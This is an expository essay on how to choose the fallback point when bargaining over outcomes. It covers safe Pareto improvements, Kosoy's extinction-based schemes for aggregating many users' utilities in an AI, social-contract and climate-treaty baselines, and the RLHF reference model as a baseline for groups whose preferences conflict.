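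Requiring an improvement to be safe can also rule out agreements that both players would expect to gain from. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the default outcome might be (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the players could agree on (3, 3) instead. If the two default outcomes are equally likely, each player expects 2 and would gain by agreeing on 3. But no safe Pareto improvement can guarantee (3, 3), because one of the players would have got 4 by default.

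A party may also worry that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two safeguards. One requires a party to make the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. The stricter one requires a party to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. A party that demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't, meets the first requirement but not the second.

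*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers parties that submit programs that can read each other and renegotiate if their demands clash. It identifies conditions under which each party would choose to renegotiate, and under which no party ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. However, each party has to believe that the others won't punish it for offering to renegotiate, and the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to test how robust the result is to objections about such beliefs.

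Even a successful renegotiation may lead to a bad outcome. In the Center's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Through their programs, they might agree to fight for control without using the device. That is better for both than destruction, but the rest of the world still faces a fight between two powerful AIs.

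The guarantee covers only the parties whose utilities count. The few people living in Aliceland and Bobbesia's desert have no delegate, so it doesn't cover them. The guarantee also compares the new instruction only with the default. Oesterheld has pointed out that a party might do better with some third instruction, so beating the default isn't enough to show that the party should choose the new one.

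Finally, making conflict harmless doesn't make the bargain fair. Rosa and Tom could agree to simulate their attacks and treat the simulated damage as real when they bargain. Neither would lose a home if the talks failed, but the bargain would still give Rosa 6 and Tom 4. Anyone who thinks Rosa shouldn't profit from coercion would have to change the fallback.

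## Human extinction as the fallback, with bargaining in two rounds

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed two fallbacks that do not depend on what people threaten to do to each other. Both are meant for an AI that serves many users and knows each user's utility function. She considers the choice of fallback point the main problem with combining those functions by Nash bargaining.

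### Maximin and the empty world

One simple candidate is the maximin payoff, the most a person can guarantee herself whatever everyone else does. Alice's maximin payoff is what she would get if everyone else tried to make the world as bad as possible for her. Kosoy calls this an unhealthy and unnatural place to start. The maximin baseline differs from the anti-utopia point only in that Alice can still defend herself, which wouldn't help her much if the others had a superintelligent AI. It also disadvantages whoever is easiest to hurt, as threats disadvantaged Tom.

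A reader defended maximin because no bargain can leave anyone below it, and because people who accept such a low starting point will agree to more deals. Kosoy replied that few people could survive entirely alone, so for most people not existing would be about as good as maximin, and possibly far better.

Maximin fallbacks also reward people for finding new ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor gives an example under a related rule for dividing money. If someone gains a costless way to do harm that an opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, they can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor suggests a kinder fallback, in which each party does whatever is best for itself once talks have failed. Rosa and Tom would then both go home, since each would lose 1 by attacking. But many situations have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor found no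 principled way to choose among them.

The other simple candidate is a world with no humans. Threats can't make this fallback worse, but it gives a veto to anyone who wants humanity to disappear. If a single psychopath prefers the empty world to every alternative, no alternative is a Pareto improvement on it, and the AI would conclude that the empty world is the best outcome.

### Leaving out one person at a time

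Kosoy's first solution builds the fallback out of smaller groups:

1. If only one person counts, the AI chooses whatever that person likes best.
2. If several people count, the AI imagines removing each of them in turn. For each removal, it works out the best outcome for the people who remain, in a world where the removed person doesn't exist.
3. Each person's fallback is the lowest utility they get from any of those outcomes. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome can still have a preference about it now.
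4. The AI then applies the Nash bargaining solution from these fallbacks.

In her example, selfish people get 1 from existing and 0 from not existing, and a psychopath loses 1 for every person who exists. The table gives the numbers for two selfish people, Ada and Leo, and the psychopath.

| Who counts | Ada | Leo | Psychopath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and the psychopath | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Leo and the psychopath | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
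| Ada and Leo | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fallback (lowest in each column) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| All three | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |

The first row comes from an even smaller step. Ada alone would choose to exist, which is worth −1 to the psychopath. The psychopath alone would choose an empty world, which is worth 0 to both. Their fallback is therefore 0 for Ada and −1 for the psychopath. If Ada exists with probability q, the product of their gains is q × (1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2. With all three people, the product is q × q × (2 − 2q), which is largest at q = 2/3.

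The psychopath starts at −2 because the fallback depends on the world that Ada and Leo would choose without her. If the fallback were the empty world, she would start at 0 and refuse everything.

With n selfish people, each exists with probability n/(n + 1). If there are eight billion, each is almost certain to exist. The psychopath still gets something, because the expected number of missing people is just under one.

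The outcome without a given person is usually the lowest for that person, but using it as their fallback, which may seem simpler, can produce a set of fallbacks that is impossible to match. Suppose a lifeboat has one place, and Ada and Leo would each rather the other had it. Without Ada, Leo takes the place, which is worth 1 to her and 0 to him. Without Leo, Ada takes it, and the values are reversed. Setting the fallback at (1, 1) would require two places. Taking the lowest value for each person gives (0, 0), and a coin toss is better than that for both. Using the lowest values always leaves at least one eligible outcome, because the best outcome for any of the smaller groups gives everyone at least their fallback.

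One reader was uncomfortable with a calculation that makes people disappear, and thought it would be horrific if anyone applied it. Kosoy answered that the AI merely considers such outcomes, and would choose one only if enough people preferred it strongly enough. She agreed that a better system might discount "nosy" preferences about how other people should live.

She also described a version in which the AI ignores the left-out person's wishes while still assuming that the person exists. This avoids strange hypothetical worlds, but it lets some fallbacks become worse than death for that person, because the others may want to hurt them. In the original version the others can't do so, because the person is imagined not to exist.

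Neither version is practical to compute directly. The AI would need to solve a separate problem for every possible group, which means more than a billion problems for 30 people.

### A bargain to avoid extinction

Kosoy's other scheme comes from a 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, who feared that many futures would be terrible even if AI did what people wanted. Kosoy thought a reasonable bargain should give each person at least a private utopia, as isolated from everyone else's as that person wished. The AI could fill it with new people, but couldn't simulate an existing person there without their consent.

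She proposed everyone dying as the fallback for this bargain. This is a natural choice if the alternative to a well-designed AI is a badly designed one that kills everyone. A commenter on Diffractor's post gives a general reason for such choices, arguing that people will prefer a deal to a breakdown only if the fallback reflects what would really happen without a deal.

The bargain then guarantees only that each person is no worse off than if everyone died, which is a much weaker guarantee than a private utopia. Wei Dai asked what would happen if a large group wanted to simulate and punish one person, and only that person and a few others objected. Kosoy accepted that Nash bargaining could treat notorious people badly.

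For example, suppose a hated celebrity's life is worth 1 − h, where h is the amount of punishment, and a million other people each have a life worth 1 + 0.01h because they like seeing the celebrity punished. Death is worth 0 to everybody. Maximising Nash's product leaves the celebrity with about 0.0001, because a million of its factors rise with h and only one falls. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which equalises gains as fractions of the most each person could get, leaves the celebrity with about 0.99. Kosoy thought this solution would probably secure the private utopias, unless people's best possible outcomes were extremely unequal.

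### The two rounds

She then found a way to protect people that doesn't rely on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It splits everything a user might care about into three parts: what that user experiences, what the other users experience, and everything that nobody observes directly. For user i, she writes these as x_i, x_−i and y. An operator D_i, which she calls the "denosing operator", changes the user's utility function u as follows:

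(D_i u)(x_i, x_−i, y) = the maximum over x′ of u(x_i, x′, y)

The new function takes the user's own experiences and the unobserved facts as given, and sets everyone else's experiences to what this user would most like them to be. If a user wants the neighbours to suffer, the function scores every outcome as if they suffered as the user wishes, so the user gains nothing by demanding their suffering.

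The AI then proceeds in four steps:

1. It sets the first fallback point at everyone dying.
2. It finds a bargain from that point using the altered utilities.
3. It works out what this bargain is worth to each user by their original utilities. These values are the second fallback point.
4. It finds a bargain from the second point using the original utilities, and carries it out.

Suppose Iris and Paul have ten units of resources to divide, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Iris also gets 4 from playing loud music in her own world, where Paul can't hear it. Paul loses k from knowing that she plays it. Death is worth 0 to both.

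Paul's altered utility assumes that Iris lives as he would like, so the music doesn't affect it. If Iris gets r units and plays her music, the first round maximises

(r + 4) × (10 − r)

which is largest at r = 3. By the altered utilities, both get 7. By his original utility, Paul gets 7 − k. The table lists Iris's utility first and compares this with a single round of Nash bargaining from extinction on the original utilities.

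| Paul's loss from the music (k) | Single round | After the first of two rounds | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| 2 | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| 6 | (5, 5) | (7, 1) | (8, 2) |

If Paul slightly dislikes the music, Iris has to give him one unit to put up with it when there is a single round of bargaining. With two rounds, she gets the same as if he didn't care, and no further deal would help both of them.

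If he strongly dislikes the music, then with a single round she gives it up and they split the resources evenly. With two rounds, he has to give her resources in exchange for her agreement. The music bothers him more than it benefits her, so she stops playing it and her share rises from three units to eight. Kosoy mentions trades like this as an advantage of bargaining, since two users can each remove something from their own utopia that the other finds unbearable.

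The altered utilities also change the incentive to exaggerate. Paul would do better to pretend that he minded the music less. If he claimed that it lowered his utility by 8 instead of 6, the result would be (9, 1), because Iris would demand more in return for stopping.

The psychopath who wants an empty world also loses her veto, because her altered utility is calculated as if the other users' experiences were already as she would like. She could refuse every change in the second round, but everyone would then keep the bargain from the first.

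The drawback of this protection is that the first bargain guarantees nobody is worse off than under extinction, but only as measured by the altered utilities. By her original preferences, the psychopath would prefer extinction to living in her private utopia while other people flourished in theirs. The final result may therefore not be a Pareto improvement on extinction, for the same reason that Randall's plan to ignore hostile wishes gave up the Pareto test.

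### Wishes that get past the operator

Another participant in the discussion imagined a user who wants to experience someone else's suffering in full detail. The user's experience would contain a copy of the victim's. If the operator treats the copy as part of the user's experience, the first round may create it, and the victim may be unable to negotiate it away in the second. If the operator treats the copy as belonging to the victim, the user could get something horrible. For example, a user who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

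Kosoy hoped to solve this with a theory she was developing of how minds fit into the physical world. In the first round, the operator would exclude running or examining other users' minds from the things a user can have preferences about. A wish to watch someone suffer would then be easy to satisfy, because the operator could interpret almost anything as that person suffering. She admitted that the theory had larger problems. Her critic replied that the user could ask for strong evidence that the victim was really suffering, without mentioning anybody's mind.

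The operator also leaves preferences about y unchanged, so Intef and Ahmose, who want different temples rebuilt from the same stones, could still disagree about the stones even if neither ever saw them. For outliers, Kosoy suggested a stronger operator that assumes both the other users' experiences and the unobserved facts are as the user would like. The AI can't apply this stronger operator to everyone, because nobody's preferences would then determine y in the first round.

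Somebody would therefore have to decide who gets the stronger operator. The critic worried that a rule aimed at people too willing to accept extinction would catch altruists who fear futures full of suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply it to anyone who would really choose extinction for that reason, and didn't expect to find many.

### Claiming that a good life is worse than death

All of this assumes that the AI knows everyone's utilities. Kosoy pointed out that users have a reason to lie about them, and there is a simple way to do so when extinction is the fallback.

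Suppose Iris and Paul are only dividing ten units of resources. If both are honest, each gets five. If Iris claims that any share below six would be worse than death, her fallback appears to be worth six units, and the Nash solution gives her eight. If both make this claim, no division satisfies both, so they get the fallback, in which everyone dies.

Kosoy suggested giving each user an AI lawyer that makes the best possible case for them. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyer, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. But she acknowledged that the result would differ from the true bargaining solution.

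A commenter replied that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. Each lawyer would claim that some acceptable outcomes were worse than death, and would stop only when the risk of ruining the agreement outweighed the gain. In the example, claiming one more unit gains the client half a unit if the agreement holds. A lawyer whose client expects about five units would keep going until the next claim added about ten percentage points to the chance that the agreement fails. Because each lawyer is unsure what the others will claim, the chance that everyone dies can't be zero.

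The AI's designers could decide not to kill anybody if the talks failed. But if the lawyers knew this, they would have less to fear from failure and lie more, which would make agreement even less likely.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were "not a very satisfactory solution" and listed other possibilities:

- A weaker AI could help scan users' brains, so that the main AI could read their values directly.
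- Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, although they might miss self-deception.
- The AI could learn from how people behaved before they had any reason to mislead it, if those records held enough information.
- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- Someone could design rules that make honesty pay, but most such rules use money, and without it there are many impossibility theorems.

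The two-round scheme removes part of the problem, because claims about other people's lives have no effect in the first round. Users could still lie about what their own lives are worth.

### People who rate death differently

Honest users could also get very different deals. Suppose two people divide ten units, and death is worth 0 to one of them and d to the other. The second person's share is (10 + d)/2, as long as that is between 0 and 10.

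| What death is worth to the second person | Second person's share | First person's share |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 10 |
| −4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |

Someone who expects to go to heaven might consider death almost as good as a long life and would get most of the resources, while someone terrified of death might get nothing. Neither has done anything to earn the difference, which doesn't depend on who needs the resources more.

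Love for other people can have the same effect as fear. Suppose a mother values her child's survival as much as eight units of resources and is bargaining with a stranger over ten. If everyone's death is worth 0 to her, they maximise (r + 8) × (10 − r), where r is her share, and she gets one unit because she has so much to lose if the talks fail. The denosing operator could prevent this by making her utilities assume that her child is fine whatever happens. Then even extinction, the first-round fallback, would be worth 8 to her, and she would get five units. But Kosoy doesn't specify whether the altered or the original utilities determine what extinction is worth in that round.

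These differences would matter less if there were plenty for everyone. Kosoy thinks most people care little about what happens far away, so a private utopia would be close to the best outcome for them. If three units were enough for a perfect life, the person in the table who rates death at −4 would lose nothing by getting only three.

At the other extreme, some people would choose extinction over any future. If the AI used only one round of bargaining, any one of them could veto everything, and Kosoy expected to have to exclude a few such outliers. Another participant thought that such people almost certainly exist, and that further reflection might not change their minds because intelligence and creativity make unusual moral views more likely. There would also be more than one way to choose whom to exclude. The denosing operator helps because it would let someone who wants to die do so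 without requiring the same of others.

Wei Dai worried that utilitarians might find the private utopias almost as disappointing as extinction. He guessed that such a future would fall about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If extinction were worth 1 and the best future 10^20, the midpoint would be 10^10, one ten-billionth of the best. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. She wanted a result the vast majority could accept, meaning one much better than extinction and good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to improve on it.

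That is a stricter requirement than beating extinction, because a plan could beat extinction and still take away most of what people own today. With extinction as the fallback, a billionaire and a beggar would both lose everything if bargaining failed, so existing property wouldn't protect anyone.

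## Existing holdings or corrected ones: social contracts and climate treaties

A baseline set at people's present holdings would guarantee a billionaire a fortune and a beggar next to nothing. The usual objection is that people own what they own partly because of conquest, slavery, theft and luck. If an agreement has to leave everyone at least as well off as they are today, nobody can take those gains back without compensating whoever holds them. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1970s, first over the social contract and later over climate treaties.

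### Starting from what people could hold by force

In *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) wrote, "We start from here, from where we are." He wanted to explain how law and property could come from agreement among self-interested people, without assuming that they had ever been equal. His theory has two baselines, one for the first agreement and one for every later reform.

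The chapter *Constitutional Contract* describes a hypothetical society without law, where people divide their effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from each other. Eventually nobody can do better by changing the mix, and everyone ends up with a fairly predictable amount, which Buchanan calls the natural distribution. This is what people are left with if they can't agree on their first contract, a kind of disarmament treaty in which they all gain by putting less effort into theft and defence.

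The natural distribution can differ from the one in which people keep what they produce, the starting point of John Locke's theory of property. Suppose a farmer can produce ten units and a thief only two. Without law, the thief steals three units using one unit of effort, so the farmer has 7 and the thief has 4. A ban on theft would put the thief back to 2, so he refuses it. But if the farmer first hands over 2.5 units, she ends up with 7.5 and he ends up with 4.5, which gives him a reason to respect her property. Buchanan uses a diagram to reach the same conclusion, that some people may accept property rights only if others first transfer goods to them.

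If one side is much stronger, the contract may resemble slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong and in return keep a little more than they could in anarchy. Buchanan included this case to make the theory fully general, not to defend it.

Once a legal order exists, reform has to start from the rights that people hold now. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan denies that this amounts to approving of those rights, since they are the only ones that exist. They also depend on the underlying balance of force. In his example, A and B would have 10 and 2 in anarchy, and peace gives each of them five more, so they have 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that each would now get 6 in anarchy. The old settlement has become fragile, and A might willingly accept 13 and 9. An even split of the gains over (6, 6) would give each of them 11, so A has conceded half of the difference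 between 15 and 11. Buchanan suspects that similar reasoning partly explains why some heirs to great fortunes support redistribution in the name of justice.

### Abolition with the owners' consent

Buchanan wanted reforms to have the agreement of everyone whose rights they would change. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that under this rule, abolishing slavery would require the slaveowners' consent. In practice, this means paying them. Buchanan also required the winners to actually compensate the losers, not just be able to. Britain did something like this in the 1830s, when Parliament paid slaveowners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

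Buchanan allowed some exceptions. Reformers could ignore "unreasonable" people who blocked a clear improvement, and third parties had no veto over changes that didn't affect their own rights. The third-party exception would rule out Gregg's and Jeff's objections, which are about what happens to other people, but not a slaveowner's, because abolition takes away a right that the law gave him.

Meadowcroft would add a right of exit, so that anyone could leave an arrangement they found intolerable. Agreements made under duress and then maintained by force would no longer count as consensual, and a slave could leave without buying the owner's permission.

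### Masters and slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier also tried to derive rules from rational bargaining, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but he rejected Buchanan's starting point. He argued that fair procedures produce an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Right constraints?*). Gauthier therefore restricted what people may bring to the negotiation with a proviso that nobody may better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. An interaction worsens someone's situation if it leaves them worse off than they would have been in the other party's absence, so merely failing to help someone doesn't violate the proviso.

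Gauthier illustrates the problem with a society of masters and slaves. Coercion is costly for the masters and painful for the slaves, so both would gain if the masters gave it up and the slaves went on serving voluntarily. Suppose there is one master and one slave, and each could produce 5 units alone. Under slavery, the master has 7 after paying for guards and the slave has 1. They could produce 12 by working together peacefully. The table lists the master first.

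| Starting point | Holdings | Left to share | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each holds by force (Buchanan) | (7, 1) | 4 | (9, 3) |
| What each would have without the other (Gauthier) | (5, 5) | 2 | (6, 6) |

Both deals split the gains evenly. Gauthier's own rule for sharing gains, which for two people matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives the same results here. The deal (9, 3) is a Pareto improvement on slavery, although it leaves the slave with less than he would have had if he had never met the master. The deal (6, 6) is not one, because the master gets one unit less than under slavery.

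Gauthier thought that the first deal was irrational as well as unfair. Once the guards have gone, the former slave can walk away and have 5 units instead of 3, so he has no reason to keep his promise. Under the second deal, walking away would leave him one unit worse off. Gauthier concluded that rational people will comply willingly only with agreements that don't build on earlier coercion.

But this argument works only if the former slave can leave. If the master could easily call the guards back, a slave who left would go back to 1, so it would be sensible to keep a bad bargain that gives 3. A powerful AI could probably enforce a bad bargain very easily. The weaker party could still object that the bargain is unfair, but could no longer undo it by refusing to cooperate.

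### What the correction leaves in place

The proviso removes gains from coercion but not from talent. Suppose the master could have produced 8 alone and the slave 2. Gauthier's starting point is then (8, 2), and splitting the remaining two units equally gives (9, 3). This is the same deal that two equally talented people reached when they bargained from slavery. Gauthier accepts such inequality because people would have their own abilities even if nobody else were around.

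Lehning finds it odd that a theory of morality by agreement rests on rights that nobody agreed to. He would have people first agree on their starting positions and then bargain over the gains. John Rawls saw no sense in asking how much better off people are than they would have been outside society, since they produce nearly everything by cooperating.

Rawls's doubt is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct today's holdings. To apply the proviso to a banker in London or a farmer in Bihar, an AI would have to work out what each would own if nobody had ever gained by harming others. Undoing even a century of history would change which people met and had children, so most people alive today wouldn't exist in the corrected world. A more modest correction could remove only recent or well-documented gains, but somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

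Gauthier also used the proviso to justify property in land and goods. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that this derivation fails because his principles give people a lot of freedom to use physical things but few rights to stop others from interfering. If so, a corrected baseline would protect much less property than Gauthier supposed.

### Why compare ownership with no ownership?

Gauthier adapted his proviso from Robert Nozick, who had adapted it from Locke. Locke held that people could claim unowned land by working it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. On a crowded planet, hardly anyone could meet that condition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick required only that nobody end up worse off than if the land had stayed open to everyone. Under his rule, people may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, but they may fence off a field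 if those who used to gather food there now live at least as well from wages and trade.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), asked why this should be the comparison. In his example, two people live off common land until one of them takes all of it and hires the other. Cohen used letters for the amounts, but numbers make the point easier to see:

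| Who owns the land | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |
| The first person | 9 | 5 |
| The second person | 5 | 9 |
| Both, sharing equally | 7 | 7 |

Nozick's test allows the first person to take the land because the second person then gets 5, rather than the 4 she would get if it stayed unowned. But she would have had 9 if she had taken it first, and 7 if they had shared it. She gets less only because she arrived later. The test also doesn't count the fact that she now has to take orders from the owner.

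Cohen objects that Nozick assumes without argument that the world starts out belonging to nobody. If it started out belonging to everybody jointly, the first person would need the second person's consent to take land. But Cohen recognised that if each joint owner can forbid the other to use any of the land, neither can do much without permission. A universal veto creates the same problem.

A company that built the first superintelligence could keep nearly all of the output, give everyone else slightly more than they had before, and still pass Nozick's test. It would fail if people had a joint claim to what the AI produces or to the natural resources it uses.

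### Paying the polluter

In climate policy, the usual baseline is business as usual, meaning the future in which countries don't agree to cut their emissions. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, claim that the world could control climate change without anyone in any generation making a sacrifice. Broome calls this approach "efficiency without sacrifice".

They explain it with an example of two islands. The wind carries smog from the factories on Windward Island to Leeward Island. The work that produces the smog is worth 3 units to Windward, and the smog does 8 units of harm to Leeward.

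| Outcome | Windward | Leeward |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 10 | 4 |
| Clean air, and Leeward pays 5.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Clean air, and Leeward pays 3.1 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Clean air, and nobody pays | 7 | 12 |

Clean air raises the total from 14 to 19. But clean air without payment is ineligible when measured from business as usual, because Windward loses 3 units. Leeward has to pay at least that much, just as Buchanan's farmer had to pay the thief. A payment of 5.5 splits the gains evenly. Windward could get more by producing extra smog before the talks. If this raised the damage to Leeward from 8 to 10, an even split would require a payment of 6.5.

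If the baseline were clean air, Windward would have to buy permission to pollute. Permission would cost at least 8, but the work is worth only 3, so the factories would stop and Leeward would pay nothing.

Gauthier's proviso helps Leeward less than one might expect. A master can't profit from slavery without a slave, but Windward would run the same factories if Leeward were uninhabited. Windward would have 10 without Leeward, and Leeward would have 12 without Windward. Together they can have at most 19, so they can't both have what they would have alone. Lehning notes that Gauthier also requires full compensation for the harm people do to each other, which would favour Leeward, since Windward would owe 8 for doing work worth 3.

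### How could future people pay?

Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who aren't born yet, and they can't send money back in time. It is as if the wind were too strong for Leeward to ship anything to Windward. Broome and Foley reply that Windward already sends gifts downwind, and it can keep some of them as compensation. In the same way, people today leave roads, cities and natural resources to their successors. People today can invest less in roads and more in wind farms without consuming any less. If future people lose 3 units' worth of roads but avoid 5 units' worth of climate damage, they gain 2.

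Pensions provide another route because generations overlap. Young people can pay higher pensions to the old, then collect higher pensions from the next generation when they retire. Through this chain, later generations can transfer resources to the original polluters, even though they will never meet them.

A real treaty would have to compensate many losers. A price on carbon would make energy more expensive for consumers, and owners of coal, oil and gas would lose income from fuel they left in the ground. Broome and Foley would pay those owners only the real value of their reserves, which is below the market price because that price reflects all known reserves, and burning them all would destroy the economy that buys the fuel. Revenue from the carbon price could replace other taxes, but it probably wouldn't cover all the compensation. They therefore propose a World Climate Bank that would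 borrow the rest, perhaps through bonds lasting 300 years. The borrowing would raise interest rates and reduce conventional investment, so future people would fund the compensation by inheriting less from that investment.

Broome and Foley don't think this is the best possible policy. They cite the Stern Review, a 2007 report for the British government, which recommended that people give up perhaps 2% of their income now for a much larger increase in world income in 150 years. The economist William Nordhaus also found that the best policy involves some sacrifice today. In RICE-10, a model of the world economy divided into regions, every Pareto-improving policy produces higher total emissions than the social optimum when transfers are possible.

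### Will states accept anything else?

Posner and Weisbach's *International Paretianism* (2013) defends the principle that a climate treaty must leave no member state worse off. They point out that this principle rules out nearly all the major proposals, and they urge people to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty. Their argument is about feasibility, since states join treaties when they expect to gain and nobody can force them.

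A treaty can pass this test and still harm individuals. For example, a government might gain from a deal that ruins its own coal miners. Weisbach later called the word "Paretianism" a mistake, because what a nation will do doesn't clearly correspond to what makes its people better off.

The feasibility argument can also work against paying polluters. Suppose rich states would rather have no treaty than make a sacrifice, and poor states would rather have no treaty than pay rich ones to stop harming them. Then no treaty is acceptable to both, just as no use of the temple stones was acceptable to both Intef and Ahmose. The argument for paying polluters therefore holds only if poor states care more about the damage than about the insult of paying to stop it.

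In *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, Budolfson calls compensating large emitters "intuitively unjust" and lists Broome, Posner, Weisbach and Sunstein among those who endorse it as the best realistic option. Broome agrees that it is unjust. He and Foley compare it to a fee that a victim pays someone to stop hurting her every day. Both end up better off, but the wrong remains. They say that emitters have no right to compensation, and they support it only because decades of negotiations have shown that governments won't accept a sacrifice. In *Efficiency and future generations*, Broome adds that a Pareto improvement would do little to correct the world's distribution of wealth.

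They would also keep the payments small, giving most of the gains to poor people and to those who have emitted little, and only a small share to the rich and the big emitters. In the island example, that means a payment of 3.1 instead of 5.5. Business as usual would still determine which treaties are eligible, but it wouldn't entitle polluters to half of the gains. Powerful states might not settle for so little, since the bargaining power that gets them compensated could also get them more.

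Lawlor, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, argues that the scheme depends on assumptions open to challenge, and that promoting it could harm both present and future generations. Payments could do harm, for example, by giving Windward a reason to produce extra smog before the talks.

### A baseline at today's wealth and power

Buchanan, like Posner and Weisbach, argues for starting from the present because people with power can refuse any other deal. That reason applies before anyone has built a superintelligent AI, when governments and companies can still block a plan or race to build their own. It is much weaker once an AI can act without their cooperation. Designers who still used present holdings as the baseline would need to show that this was fair, which the feasibility argument doesn't do.

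For wealth, the choice of baseline may matter less than it seems. Suppose one person owns 91 units and nine others own one each, and an AI increases the total from 100 to 10,000. Guaranteeing everyone's present holdings takes only 100 units. If the AI shares the rest equally, the rich person has 1,081 and the others have 991 each. If it instead multiplies everyone's wealth by 100, the rich person has 9,100 and the others have 100 each. Both plans are Pareto improvements, so the baseline doesn't settle the important decision of how to divide the gains.

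Power is harder to compensate for, because one person's power over others can't grow as those others become freer. A dictator who cares more about ruling than about any amount of money could veto his subjects' freedom forever. The present would then be a worse baseline for his subjects than for people who are merely poor. Meadowcroft's right of exit would help them, but only by taking away something the dictator now has.

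Future people are among those affected who cannot take part in the negotiation. Economists often take the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, from interest rates in financial markets. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, objects that these markets reflect only the preferences of people alive today. At Nordhaus's market rate of about 6%, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $3 today, compared with about $290 at the Stern Review's rate of 1.25%. The Pareto test also cannot easily include future people, because climate policy changes who is born. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, describes a new definition of efficiency that handles this, but says that the definition makes the economic lessons less useful in practice.

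Others are alive but have nothing to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses disability and animals together in its entry on contractarianism, the view that morality rests on mutually beneficial agreement. Gauthier accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside his theory, because others don't gain by cooperating with them. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier's ban on taking advantage of people covers only "any other co-operator". If AI systems eventually did all useful work better and more cheaply than people, most of humanity might lose the proviso's protection too.

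Representing animals in the bargain wouldn't be enough if the baseline remained the status quo. A caged hen would be guaranteed only a life no worse than her current one, and her owner could veto her release unless somebody paid him. Using a world without humans as the baseline doesn't help either, because farmers bred her and she wouldn't exist in that world. If nobody represents her, she depends on people who care about animals, such as Arbital's vegans, and they would have to use some of their own bargaining power to help her.

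## The starting model as the baseline when training on several groups' preferences

Companies already train AI systems on the preferences of people who disagree. The training starts from an existing model, which developers can test, so using that model as the baseline doesn't require a forecast. But the model may already suit some groups better than others.

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

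1. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions, known as the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward function that gives higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer.
3. The developers adjust the model to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The penalty is λ × KL. Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ more, and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the tuned model is a tilted version of the reference model:

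new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ)

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes RLHF as combining two sets of preferences, one from the reward and one from the reference model. In that sense, the reference model is more like an extra party than a minimum that every group must reach.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model is zero if the model is unchanged, so the best tuned model must have at least as high an expected reward as the reference model. But if the reward is an average over groups, one group's expected reward can fall while the average rises.

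### A penalty on distance

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from Group A, who like detailed answers, and 20% from Group B, who like short ones. Both groups are fairly happy with a short summary followed by details. Suppose also that the learned reward is the average of the two groups' utilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that a group's influence grows with its share when developers pool all the comparisons.

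| Answer | Group A | Group B | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Summary, then details | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reference model gives each kind of answer a third of the time, which is worth 0.53 to each group. The next table compares it with four other models.

| Model | Group A | Group B | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
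| RLHF, strong penalty (λ = 1) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| RLHF, weak penalty (λ = 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Highest reward with neither group below the reference | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Nash bargaining from the reference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

Group B ranks the three answers in the opposite order to the learned reward, so it loses at any penalty strength, though a stronger penalty makes the loss smaller. Like the side-effect penalties, the KL penalty measures how much has changed, not who is worse off. The two models that hurt neither group are further from the reference model than the two that hurt Group B. Even within a distance of 0.03, a model could give the summary answer 45% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, which is worth about 0.545 to each group.

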